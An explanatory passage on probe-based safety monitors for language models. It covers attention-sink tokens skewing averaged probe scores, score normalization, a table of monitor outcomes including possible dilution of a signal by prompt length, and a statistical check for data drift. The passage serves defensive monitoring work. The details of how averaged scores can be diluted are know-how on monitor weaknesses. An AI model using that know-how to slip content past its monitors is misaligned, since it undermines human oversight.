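Leaving out the first token and other attention sinks matters most for probes that average raw scores. Suppose a typical token's activation vector has length 100 and the first token's is 310 times as long, as in Llama-3.1-8B. If the first token's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.02 to the probe's direction, it scores 620. This adds 6.2 to the average of a 100-token prompt but only 0.62 to that of a 1,000-token prompt, so the shorter of two otherwise similar prompts reaches the same threshold more easily.

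Scores are easier to interpret in units of the gap between the average harmless and the average harmful example. If harmless examples average 1 and harmful ones 10, a score of 40 is 4.3 gaps above the harmless average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this unit for steering strength, so that strengths can be compared across directions and layers. According to the paper, thresholds aren't comparable between types of probes, or between familiar and unfamiliar data.

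With these readings, a monitor can give more than two results:

| Raw score | Normalized score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below its threshold | Below its threshold | No alarm |
| Above its threshold, within the calibrated range | Above its threshold | Alarm |
| Above its threshold, within the calibrated range | Below its threshold | Possible dilution, needs review |
| Below its threshold | Above its threshold | Unusually short activation, needs review |
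| Above the calibrated range | Any | Outside the calibrated range |

An unfamiliar activation should also count as outside the calibrated range, even if both scores are low. A result outside that range should lead to a different kind of check, such as having a language model read the text itself, rather than being treated as the most severe alarm or as no alarm.

The number of scores above the calibrated range can also indicate whether the data have shifted. If the calibration data contain m harmless conversations and new ones come from the same source, each new one has a 1/(m + 1) chance of exceeding the highest calibration score. With 10,000 calibration conversations and a million new ones a day, about 100 a day will exceed it even if nothing has changed. If thousands do, the data have probably shifted, and the monitor needs a new threshold.
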